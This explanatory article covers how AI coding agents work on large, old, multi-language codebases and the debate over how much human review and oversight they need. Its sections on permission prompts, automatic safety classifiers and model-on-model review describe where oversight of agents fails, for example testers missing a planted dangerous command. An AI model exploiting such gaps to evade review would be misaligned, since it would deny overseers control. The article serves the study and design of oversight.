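# AI coding agents in large, legacy, multi-language codebases, and where human oversight is still needed

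## How a coding agent works on an existing codebase

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop to search and edit files, run commands and read the results until it judges the task done. Older coding assistants could read only the file a programmer had open, while an agent works across a whole codebase, the full source code of a system, so it can repair and extend existing software. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of the proposed changes in the customer-service software company's two main codebases, and that over 19% are approved without a human reviewer.

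People disagree about how much of the work humans should keep, especially in systems that have millions of lines, are older than the people who maintain them, or use several languages. In such systems, neither the agent nor the person checking its work can count on seeing everything a change affects.

### One bug fix, step by step

*Explore the context window*, a page in the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes the repair of a login fault, with representative figures. In the example, a website renews its users' login credentials in the background and then rejects those users with error 401, the code for "not logged in". A programmer reports the fault to Claude Code in one sentence.

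The model only reads and writes text. Software called the harness supplies its tools, manages what it reads and sets its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code follows the same basic pattern. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with only a message. The model may report a fix in that message, but the loop does not ensure that the fix is correct.

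The model can take into account only the text in its context window, which limits the total text it can read and write in one call. Providers measure and bill this text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic gives an example with a window of 200,000 tokens.

| Step | Tokens added | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The harness loads its instructions, the project's notes and lists of tools | 7,850 | Nothing |
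| The programmer types the bug report | 45 | All of it |
| The agent opens three code files and one test file | 6,900 | The file names |
| The harness adds the project's own rules for those files | 670 | One-line notices |
| The agent searches the project for mentions of the credential | 600 | That the search ran |
| The agent explains the cause: the old credential expires too early | 800 | All of it |
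| The agent edits the code and adds a test; a formatting tool tidies both | 1,220 | The edits |
| The agent runs the tests | 1,200 | The number that passed |
| The agent summarises its work | 400 | All of it |

The total is 19,685 tokens, about a tenth of the window, and two fifths of it was there before the programmer typed anything. The programmer sees little of what the agent read. The agent has seen only four files and some lines of search results, and has no information about the rest of the project beyond its notes and rules. Knowledge outside the files is even harder for it to reach. In *Harness engineering*, an account of a product that OpenAI built with Codex, Lopopolo (2026) writes that whatever an agent cannot bring into its context while running might as well not exist for it, and gives chat threads, shared documents and people's heads as examples of where such knowledge sits.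 If a phone app in another repository (the store that holds a project's files and their history) relies on the old timing of the credential, the agent can fix the website, pass every test and still break the app.

In Anthropic's example, the tests pass on the first attempt. When a test fails, the harness adds the error output to the prompt, and the model reads it, edits the code again and reruns the tests. Real repairs can take many such rounds. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, traced Claude Code as it fixed a reported fault in Ansible, an open-source tool for configuring servers. The agent found the right file on its second call to the model, then made 27 calls to explore related tests and their sample data. It made its first edit at call 29 and used another 21 calls to test and recheck the fix. The fix worked, and the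 whole repair took 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens.

That figure is so high because every call resends the whole conversation. Prompt caching lowers the price because the provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the harness resends it. As Bolin explains, this works only where the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, so the harness adds new material at the end, and changing the list of tools partway through can be expensive. Sepidband and colleagues measured runs of unmodified Claude Code and found that 96 to 98% of all tokens came from the cache.

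A long task can still fill the window. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests, important snippets of code and the errors so far, but the model no longer has the exact code it read earlier. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may also disappear, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads.

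When the agent has finished, it can open a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the main code. The reviewer receives a description and the added and deleted lines, which in the login fix are edits to two files. The pull request does not list the files that the agent never opened.

### Size, age and mixed languages

Programmers use "legacy" loosely for any big, old or awkward system. The word covers three different difficulties, and a data-processing pipeline described in Meta (2026) has all of them. The pipeline has more than 4,100 files in four repositories and three languages, and Meta's agents at first performed poorly on it.

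**Size** means there is more code than the agent can read. If Meta's files were as long on average as the four in the login fix, the pipeline would contain about seven million tokens, 35 times the window in Anthropic's example and seven times a window of one million. The agent has to choose which files to open, and it can miss the one that matters. Without a guide to the pipeline, Meta's agents used 15 to 25 tool calls on exploration alone.

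**Age** means that knowledge is missing from the code. Dozens of values in Meta's pipeline are labeled "deprecated", which normally means that they are obsolete and will eventually be removed. These values must never be removed, because the system needs them to read data in its stored format. The engineers knew this but had not written it down, so an agent asked to tidy the file would seem to have good reason to delete them. A program's age in years matters less than who is left to ask about it. A five-year-old program whose authors have all left can be missing more knowledge than a well-documented thirty-year-old one. Some of this knowledge can be recovered. Meta's agents found more than 50 such unwritten patterns by reading every file, including the comments, but they could not have found a rule that left no trace in the files.

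When a codebase **mixes languages**, no single compiler checks the links between them. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run and rejects many kinds of inconsistency. Meta's pipeline combines settings in Python, services in C++ and scripts in Hack, a language Meta developed from PHP. If an agent renames a field in the Python settings while a C++ service still uses the old name, the C++ compiler reports no error because it never reads the Python file, and the fault appears only when the service runs. Adding one data field to the pipeline affects six subsystems that must stay consistent, and Meta reports that its agents often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

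A codebase can be large, old or multi-language without being all three. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in August 2025, and five months later it held about a million lines, all written by Codex, with the design documents stored beside the code. That codebase is large but new. A payroll program of a few thousand lines whose author retired in 1995 would be small but old. A longer context window would help an agent work on the OpenAI codebase but do little for the payroll program, so a good result on a large new codebase is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on an old one.

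### Tests, technical debt and review

A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Tests exist largely to catch regressions, where something that worked before a change fails after it. The agent in the login example added a test for its repair, which should fail if a later change brings the fault back. Tests catch regressions only in the behaviour they check, and legacy code often has few tests.

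Before anyone can run the tests, someone has to build the project by installing the software it depends on and compiling the code. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents failed to set up a working environment in 65% of cases. The paper's own system, a set of specialised agents at Microsoft that ran mainly on the 2025 model GPT-5, succeeded with 78% of repositories.

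Tests can also miss code that is hard to maintain. The agent could have repaired the login by copying the renewal code into a second file and correcting the copy. Every test might pass, but the next programmer would have two versions to maintain. Such shortcuts are called technical debt because they make later changes slower, riskier or more expensive. Lopopolo compares it to a high-interest loan, best paid down in small, steady instalments. Old systems often have a lot of technical debt, and Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, points out that this also makes automatic checking harder. A tool can enforce the boundaries between parts of a program only if those boundaries are clear, so such checks are hardest to build in the legacy code that most needs them.

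Programmers traditionally rely on code review, in which another programmer reads a change before it joins the main code, to catch what tests miss. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, divides the purpose of review into verification (confirming that the change works) and alignment (agreeing on what to build and how). Agents and tests can do much of the verification. Alignment draws on knowledge that Böckeler says human developers have and agents lack, such as which conventions the system depends on, which are only habit, and which technical debts the business has chosen to tolerate. A reviewer at Meta who knew the pipeline would immediately stop the deletion of a "deprecated" value. Reviewers also miss problems, and GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that clean code and passing tests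 make it easy to approve a change that adds technical debt.

Most published figures on coding agents come from benchmarks, which use hidden tests instead of a reviewer to check the agent's work. To build one from real projects, Li and colleagues collect fault reports from GitHub along with the pull requests that resolved them. They discard unclear reports, restore each project to its state just before the human fix, and build it. They keep a task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. The agent receives the report and the old code, but not the fix or the hidden tests. In SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, two widely used benchmarks of this type, the agent resolves a task when the tests that used to fail now pass and the specified tests that used to pass still do. Sepidband and colleagues ran unmodified Claude Code with low reasoning effort on 158 SWE-bench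 Pro tasks. It resolved 43.0% with Haiku 4.5 and 52.5% with Sonnet 5. Neither model is among the strongest as of December 2026.

Li and colleagues started with 2,200 candidate tasks in C and C++, which this procedure reduced to 253. It excluded projects that would not build and fixes that no test could confirm. A neglected legacy system is likely to have both problems.

### How closely people follow the work

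The closest supervision is approval of each step. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. This mainly protects against damage during the work, since the harness can undo file edits but not a command that has altered a remote database. It does little to ensure that the finished change is sound, and people tire of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and secretly replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the gap may be narrower in real work. The automatic check became the default on most individual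 and team plans in August 2026. Users are more critical when they review larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts, compared with 3% of requests for a single action.

In a looser arrangement, the agent works alone until it opens a pull request, which a person then reads and approves. Vercel used to require human review for every change to its largest repository, more than 400 a week. By April 2026 it required human review only for selected changes. A language model now labels each pull request high or low risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. Changes to authentication count as high risk, so the login fix would still go to a person. Vercel did not have to reverse any of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review during the trial. That is encouraging for styling and documentation, but Vercel sells the agent that approved the changes,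 and a count of reversals would not reveal technical debt.

Other teams judge an agent's code mainly by its outcomes. Rootly, whose software helps companies manage outages, releases a feature to its own team, then to a handful of customers, then to 10% and finally to everyone. InfoQ (2026) quotes its engineers as calling this rollout the real review. On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, people may read pull requests but do not have to; they set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the results. Judging by outcomes suits faults that appear quickly and that a team can reverse. It is less suited to faults such as an error in an interest calculation, which might run for months before a customer noticed.

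Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, sorts these arrangements by what people do when they dislike a result. Someone "in the loop" corrects the code or tells the agent to do so. Someone "on the loop" changes the instructions and checks that produced the code. Someone "outside the loop" describes the software they want and leaves the method to the agent. If the login repair did break the phone app, a programmer in the loop would fix the credential code, and a programmer on the loop would add a test that runs the website and the app together.

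## Three views on how much of the work people should keep

Teams already use all of these arrangements, but they disagree about which is safe in a large, old system. There are three main views. Supporters of full delegation think people need only set goals, because agents can do the work and check it. Supporters of approving every change think a person must understand and accept each change before anyone uses it. Supporters of oversight through checks want people to design the specifications, tests and limits, and to read only selected changes. Nearly everyone allows some exceptions, so the dispute is mainly about how to handle ordinary changes that nobody has flagged as risky.

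### Full delegation

In *My Robot Army* (2026), Bronsdon writes, "I don't read code anymore." He sets the task and its limits, agents do the work and gather evidence that it is correct, and another model checks that evidence and answers his questions. He makes an exception for critical infrastructure and code whose failure could kill people. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Addy Osmani, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, describes the similar case of Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, lets an automated gate check the code, and steps in when an agent gets stuck.

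The fullest academic statement comes from Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*. Combined with the argument from the trend in capabilities, the case has three premises:

1. Agents can already do most routine software work, and the length of task they can manage is growing exponentially.
2. Agents can serve every purpose of code review faster and at lower cost than people can.
3. Once agents write the code, compulsory human review gives little real assurance and holds everything up.

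Monperrus supports the claim about review by taking each purpose of review in turn. A human reviewer looking for defects usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of each function. Agents can also enforce naming and style, and explain each change to the rest of the team. He argues that people approve an agent's code because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. He cites earlier research in which developers at large organisations spent 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. His paper draws on existing studies and includes no new experiment.

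Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Those exceptions could cover much of the code in a bank's ledger or a government payroll system.

The best-known evidence of the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. It measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the agent runs. A model's chance of success can vary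 widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year of growth at that pace, roughly tenfold, would bring the longest to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

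The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same margin applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

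METR also tested work that is hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement there too, but the picture is less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

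Supporters of human approval can answer the trend argument with METR's description of its tasks. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, and compares a model's performance with that of a new hire or freelancer who has little context. It also says that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. Work on legacy systems is often like this. Deleting one of the "deprecated" values in Meta's pipeline would take a few minutes, well within any recent model's horizon. It is dangerous because the agent lacks a fact that the ability to complete longer tasks does not supply.

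Company data also show a gap between benchmarks and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those figures concern research work and provide little direct evidence about old code, but they are a reason to expect an agent in an unfamiliar setting to handle tasks shorter than 27 hours.

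Supporters of oversight through checks object to models checking models. Osmani warns that a writer, a reviewer and a judge from the same model family can make the same mistakes and confidently agree. He adds that a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. Monperrus proposes using several different models and training reviewers to admit uncertainty. A test that Osmani reports gives some support to using different models. An engineer ran four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places that drew a comment, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. The tools mostly found different things, which also suggests that each one misses a great deal, unless most of the comments were false alarms.

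Osmani accepts Chen's method for someone working alone. Chen has no large team and no ten-year-old system to maintain, and Osmani expects a team with many users to get far worse results from the same method.

### Approval of every change

Oren Eini, who works on software meant to last for decades, uses agents and expects engineers to do better with them than without them. In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, he objects to letting them replace an engineer's understanding. The case for approving every change rests on three premises:

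1. Old systems depend on constraints that nobody recorded, so an agent can break one without any warning from the code or tests.
2. A team that does not understand its code loses control of it.
3. Someone must answer for a failure, and a model cannot.

Osmani gives the best description of such constraints, although he does not think people should read everything. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026) uses "brownfield" for systems whose repository no longer fully describes how they behave. Some of what matters lies in other services, old workarounds and other teams' expectations. An agent working unsupervised in such a system may produce code that runs but has the wrong design and brittle tests.

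Eini's main concern is loss of control. He thinks engineers need to know how data moves through the system, how its parts relate and where things are, though they need not remember every line. Without that knowledge, they approve changes they cannot understand. His example is a codebase that gains 30,000 lines of dense AI-written code a day, which nobody could meaningfully maintain. His remedy is to design the system as clear parts with clear boundaries, so that the agent and the reviewer can work on one part without thinking about the rest, and each change stays small enough to review. Those boundaries are harder to create in an old system whose parts have come to depend on each other, and his standard would probably slow agents down the most there.

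Eini calls chains of agents that write, test and review one another's code "genuinely insane" for anything that matters. He points to production failures at Amazon and Microsoft but gives no details or sources, so the examples add little to his argument.

In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, Allspaw (2026) replies to Monperrus that an agent that can perform each function of review cannot necessarily replace the reviewer. When an experienced engineer says "I don't understand this", the confusion shows that the code is too complex, badly divided or unclear in its purpose. A model can process almost any code, so it does not give that warning. This warning matters most in systems that people will have to repair during an outage. It would matter less if people never had to work on the code again, which supporters of full delegation expect.

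Readable code might matter even then. Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on testing and software design, argues in *party of one for code review* that the model must still be able to understand and modify the code, and that this requires code he can understand and modify himself. If he is right, a reviewer's confusion is an early sign that agents will have trouble with the code too.

Accountability is the least disputed of the three premises. Osmani writes that nobody can page a model at 3 a.m. and that whoever merges a change owns it, while Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a responsible person. But a person can be responsible for a change without reading it, just as a manager can be responsible for a bridge without checking every weld, as long as someone has good reason to trust the welds.

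Supporters of full delegation reply that reviewers often approve changes without really understanding them. A reviewer can enforce an unwritten rule only if they know it. Once everyone who knew it has left, a human reviewer may be no better informed than the agent, and less likely to search ten years of history for clues.

Those who favour checks reply that people can no longer read everything at the speed agents work. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. A team may keep the rule officially but stop following it. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI more heavily. He notes that nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Faros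 sells tools for measuring software teams, a commercial interest that Osmani points out.

Review also spreads knowledge through a team, and Brian Houck worries that automating it would end this, along with mentoring and shared ownership. *Shift Left Needs Artifacts, Not Just Conversations* (Martinelli, 2026) reports Rachel Laycock's reply that teams should not wait for review to have those conversations. Programmers can share knowledge by working in pairs, and they can agree on a design by drawing it up together before anyone writes the code.

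### Oversight through checks

Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line that a model generated. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he withdraws that advice but insists that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. He discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents write code faster than people can read it carefully, so reading every line cannot last.
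2. Changes differ greatly in how much damage a mistake would do and how easily a team could undo it.
3. People can turn much of what they know into written rules and automatic checks that apply to every later change.
4. Models make some of the same mistakes as one another, so people must set the limits and decide what ships.

Programmers already trust compilers and other tools that generate code nobody reads. Osmani explains that engineers could certify older code generators, but a language model does not reliably give the same answer twice, so trust has to come from the checks around the model. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code eventually, and to do so sooner where unread work is easy to check and the failures that checks miss are easy to undo. Both are easy for the colour of a button but hard for an old interest calculation with few tests.

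Osmani applies this to old codebases by dividing them into zones. Green code is isolated and has good tests, so agents can work on it freely. Yellow code has mixed quality, and agents may change it only after someone writes characterization tests, which record what the code does now, whether or not anyone intended it. Red code includes login, billing, payroll and anything else that only a few people understand. A person works with the agent on every step of a change to red code, or the team leaves the code alone.

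Osmani has a person draw the map because he expects that an agent would start in the most dangerous file if it could choose. A yellow area becomes green once it has tests and its owner has reviewed the agent's first changes there. How far an agent may act alone depends on how much damage it could do, how visible a fault would be and how easily the team could recover. Osmani considers the model's own confidence a poor guide.

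He also advises teams to write down only what the code cannot show, such as the reasons for a strange design, business rules, and limits that other systems impose. Before anyone changes yellow or red code, he wants an agent to study the area and write a short memo. The memo lists who owns the code, what calls it, which tests cover it, and which questions remain open, with evidence for each claim. Without the memo, the next agent has to repeat the research.

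Markus Eisele, who writes for the technical publisher O'Reilly, recalls in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (2026) his argument that work with agents must be specified well enough that its correctness can be checked. His later essay, *Cheap Code, Expensive Confidence* (2026), is about choosing what to automate and developing the expertise to check it. Martinelli agrees with Laycock that teams should encode design constraints as automatic checks, and adds that a conversation alone is soon forgotten.

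Some large companies already work this way. On the Claude Code team, tests and several reviewing agents examine each change, and a classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that the team's number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Meta's RADAR system approves selected low- and medium-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people. According to DX's *what are code reviews even for*, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and the team reverses the changes RADAR handles about a third as often as others.

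Both results are encouraging, but with large caveats. Anthropic sells the agent that did the reviewing, and Claude Code is a young product. RADAR handles safer changes by design, so those changes ought to need fewer reversals even if RADAR made no difference. Neither result shows how the method would work in a codebase that predates the people who maintain it.

The strongest reply from supporters of human approval is that people can write down only what they know. Whoever draws Osmani's map must understand the system well enough to recognise the red areas, and programmers have usually gained that understanding by reading and changing code. If they stop, they may gradually lose the knowledge their checks depend on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. Eini does not ask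 for a complete one either, so the disagreement is about how much understanding a person can lose before their checks stop being useful.

Specifications have a similar weakness. Jonathan Corbet, a Linux kernel developer, drew attention to an O'Reilly post suggesting that good specifications could make code review unnecessary. Lars Marowsky-Brée replied that this would be fine once generative AI could translate specifications reliably and deterministically. Supporters of checks already accept that models are unreliable in this way, so they want tests as well. But tests also have gaps.

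Supporters of full delegation can argue that designing checks is the next job for agents. Meta's agents have recovered some unwritten rules, and a model already decides which Claude Code changes a person sees. If agents come to write better specifications and risk maps than people, people in this arrangement could be left only with setting goals. The trend in METR's evaluation-design tasks points that way, but a rating of "borderline above the bar" is a weak basis for giving agents the job in a red zone.

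### What each view predicts

Who should answer for a failure is partly a matter of law and values, and no experiment can settle it. Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and each view leads to different predictions. The table gives each view in a plain form that several proponents would qualify.

| Question | If full delegation is right | If approval of every change is right | If oversight through checks is right |
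|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents find the relevant code in a system too large for their context window? | Yes, and with less help each year | Not reliably, and they will miss links that an experienced engineer knows | Usually, if the system has clear boundaries and a guide |
| Can agents work across languages and repositories? | Yes, by tracing and testing the links themselves | They will keep breaking links that no tool checks | Yes, where people have added checks on the links |
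| Can agents recover unwritten rules? | Yes, mostly from code, history and data | Many rules exist only in people's memories | Partly, and people must write down the rest |
| Do passing tests show that a change is sound? | Yes, if agents add tests and different models review the work | No, and serious faults will keep getting through | Only for behaviour that the tests cover well |
| Do human reviewers catch what agents and tests miss? | Rarely enough that routine review is not worth its cost | Often, above all in old code | Yes, when they read a few risky changes carefully |
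| Does code that nobody reads become harder to change? | No, because agents can keep it in order | Yes, until the team loses control of it | Only where no check protects its structure |
| Do agents cost less than the human work they replace? | Yes, for nearly all changes | Not once the team counts later failures and repairs | Yes for routine changes, less often for risky ones |

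## How agents cope with code that exceeds the context window

Assuming 10 tokens per line, a million lines of code is 10 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a context window of one million tokens for the model of that name, released in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same size for OpenAI's September 2026 model. The code is therefore ten times the size of either window, and the agent also needs room for its instructions, test results and edits.

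The ratio of tokens to lines depends on the language and the code's layout. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* equates one million tokens with about 300,000 lines, or 3.3 tokens a line, so a million lines would need a little over three one-million-token windows. By both estimates, one window can hold a system of 50,000 lines but not one of a million. Windows may keep growing, so it also matters how well a model would use a whole system that fit in its window.

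### Why a bigger window would not be enough

Most models perform worse on long texts than on short ones. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to one million tokens, with tasks that included finding facts, reasoning and understanding code. Models' scores for lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than their scores for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, while GLM-4.7's fell by 60.5% with its reasoning mode off. When a text exceeded a model's window, the testers cut out the middle, so part of the average drop comes from text that some models never received.

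Retrieval, the task of finding particular items in the text, was among the worst affected. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 out of 100. Code understanding fell less for many models. Retrieval scores barely correlated with code scores (0.07 at 128,000 tokens), so they are a poor basis for choosing a model for a large codebase.

Models can begin to lose accuracy well below a million tokens. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and the median loss of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents. A compiler or a test would catch many invented details in code, so these results may overstate the danger for a coding agent.

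The newest models have nearly solved the simplest version of the problem. In one standard test, a model must find the right item among eight near-identical ones in a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, up from 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long texts (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*).

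Following a chain of links is harder than finding one item. The GraphWalks test fills the prompt with a list of connections in a network, which the model must trace. With a million tokens of connections, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model scored 97.5 at finding the items that link directly to a given one and 79.4 at working outwards through the network, according to Agentpedia, which restates figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The second score was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Finding which functions call a given function is a task of the direct kind, but finding what a change could break requires tracing the whole chain.

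The content of a long text may matter more than its length. A language model spreads a fixed amount of attention over everything in its window. If the passage it needs has a relevance score of s, and every other piece of text has a score of s_j, the passage receives this share:

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j))

If the passage scores 10, it gets 96% of the attention when it competes with a thousand unrelated tokens that each score 0, but only 17% when it competes with five near-copies that also score 10.

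*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this idea on five small open models. Each had to recall a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around the sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when Liu replaced the filler with the same amount of text made up of sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

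Some of that loss was unavoidable, because nothing in the question marks the correct code, and even a perfect reader who saw two codes for the river could only guess. The models were also far smaller than those in coding agents. But length did do harm in another experiment, where blank padding to 4,096 tokens cut the same model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%.

Old codebases contain many near-copies of the same code. A bank's system might have three versions of an interest calculation, with only a setting elsewhere to show which one runs. An agent that loaded the whole system would have all three in its context window, while an agent that started at the screen showing the interest and followed the calls might read only the version in use.

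### How agents choose what to read

Because the codebase does not fit in the context window, the agent loads a little of it at a time. The login fault from Anthropic's example shows how each method of choosing what to load works and what it can miss.

**Text search** usually comes first. To find the code that uses a login credential, for example, the agent searches for the credential's name, opens the most promising files, and searches again for names it finds there. This works in any language and always reflects the current code. But it misses code that refers to the credential by another name or assembles the name while running, and the agent gets no warning that it missed anything.

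**A semantic index** stores a numerical representation of the meaning of each piece of code, so a search for "login expiry" can find a function that contains neither word. Salesforce recommends finding the relevant modules this way and then reading only the critical files. The index needs updating after each code change, and because searches match by similarity, they can return an unused copy of a function along with the one in use.

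**A dependency map** records which parts of a program call or import which others. It can list everything that calls the credential code, whatever names the callers use. Accurate maps are hard to build, especially across languages. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that trace calls to judge whether a known security flaw affects a project. One of them, Go's own checker, needs a project that builds, and it completed only 19 of 30 cases. A map may also include paths that the program can never take. Of these tools' false alarms, 70% concerned flaws in code that experts had judged unreachable.

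When the context window fills, agents summarise earlier work to make room. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves, and an agent without that detail may repeat a failed fix. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. The model can then recover a lost test result, provided it identifies the need to search for it.

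**Sub-agents** are separate model sessions that an agent can give part of a task to. In the experiments in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.5 and could have a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, search the repository for particular files. A sub-agent can read fifty files and return one paragraph, which keeps the files out of the main agent's context window. But the main agent then depends on that paragraph. If the sub-agent opened the phone app's code and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant, the paragraph may not mention the app.

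**Instruction files**, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold standing advice about a repository, and the harness loads them at the start of each session. A typical file describes the project's layout, the commands that build and test it, and the team's conventions. It shares the context window with much other material. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one Claude Code request, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the total, and most of the rest was the harness's own instructions and tool descriptions. A team's file can repeat or contradict those instructions.

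### Whether instruction files help

Agent makers recommend these instruction files, and more than 60,000 public repositories contain one. Gloaguen and colleagues measured their effect with four models (Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder). They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 less popular ones whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted the tasks with no file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

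Neither the generated files nor the developers' files changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and by 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23%, because agents followed them and so ran more tests and read more code. Nearly all the files generated by three of the four models contained an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as agents without one.

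Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. In 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of the time without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% of the time without one and 56.9% with one. The study was small, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

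One file in Khatri's study, which warned that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did save time. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about a quarter sooner. An agent can list directories for itself, but it cannot learn how slow a test suite is by reading the code. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise teams to write down only requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere in the repository.

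Both studies used open-source Python projects, and such code is common in models' training data. Neither included anything like Meta's pipeline, where agents needed to know that certain values must never be deleted. A file that states such a rule could prevent a serious mistake without raising the average score on ordinary bug fixes.

Committing files with instructions or settings for AI tools may also improve the quality of a project's code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares open-source projects for which agents were the first AI coding tool. After the projects adopted agents, a measure of code complexity rose 27% in those that had committed such files and 53% in those that had not. The difference may instead arise because disciplined teams are more likely both to write such files and to keep their code simple, and the researchers treat the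 result as a hypothesis to test.

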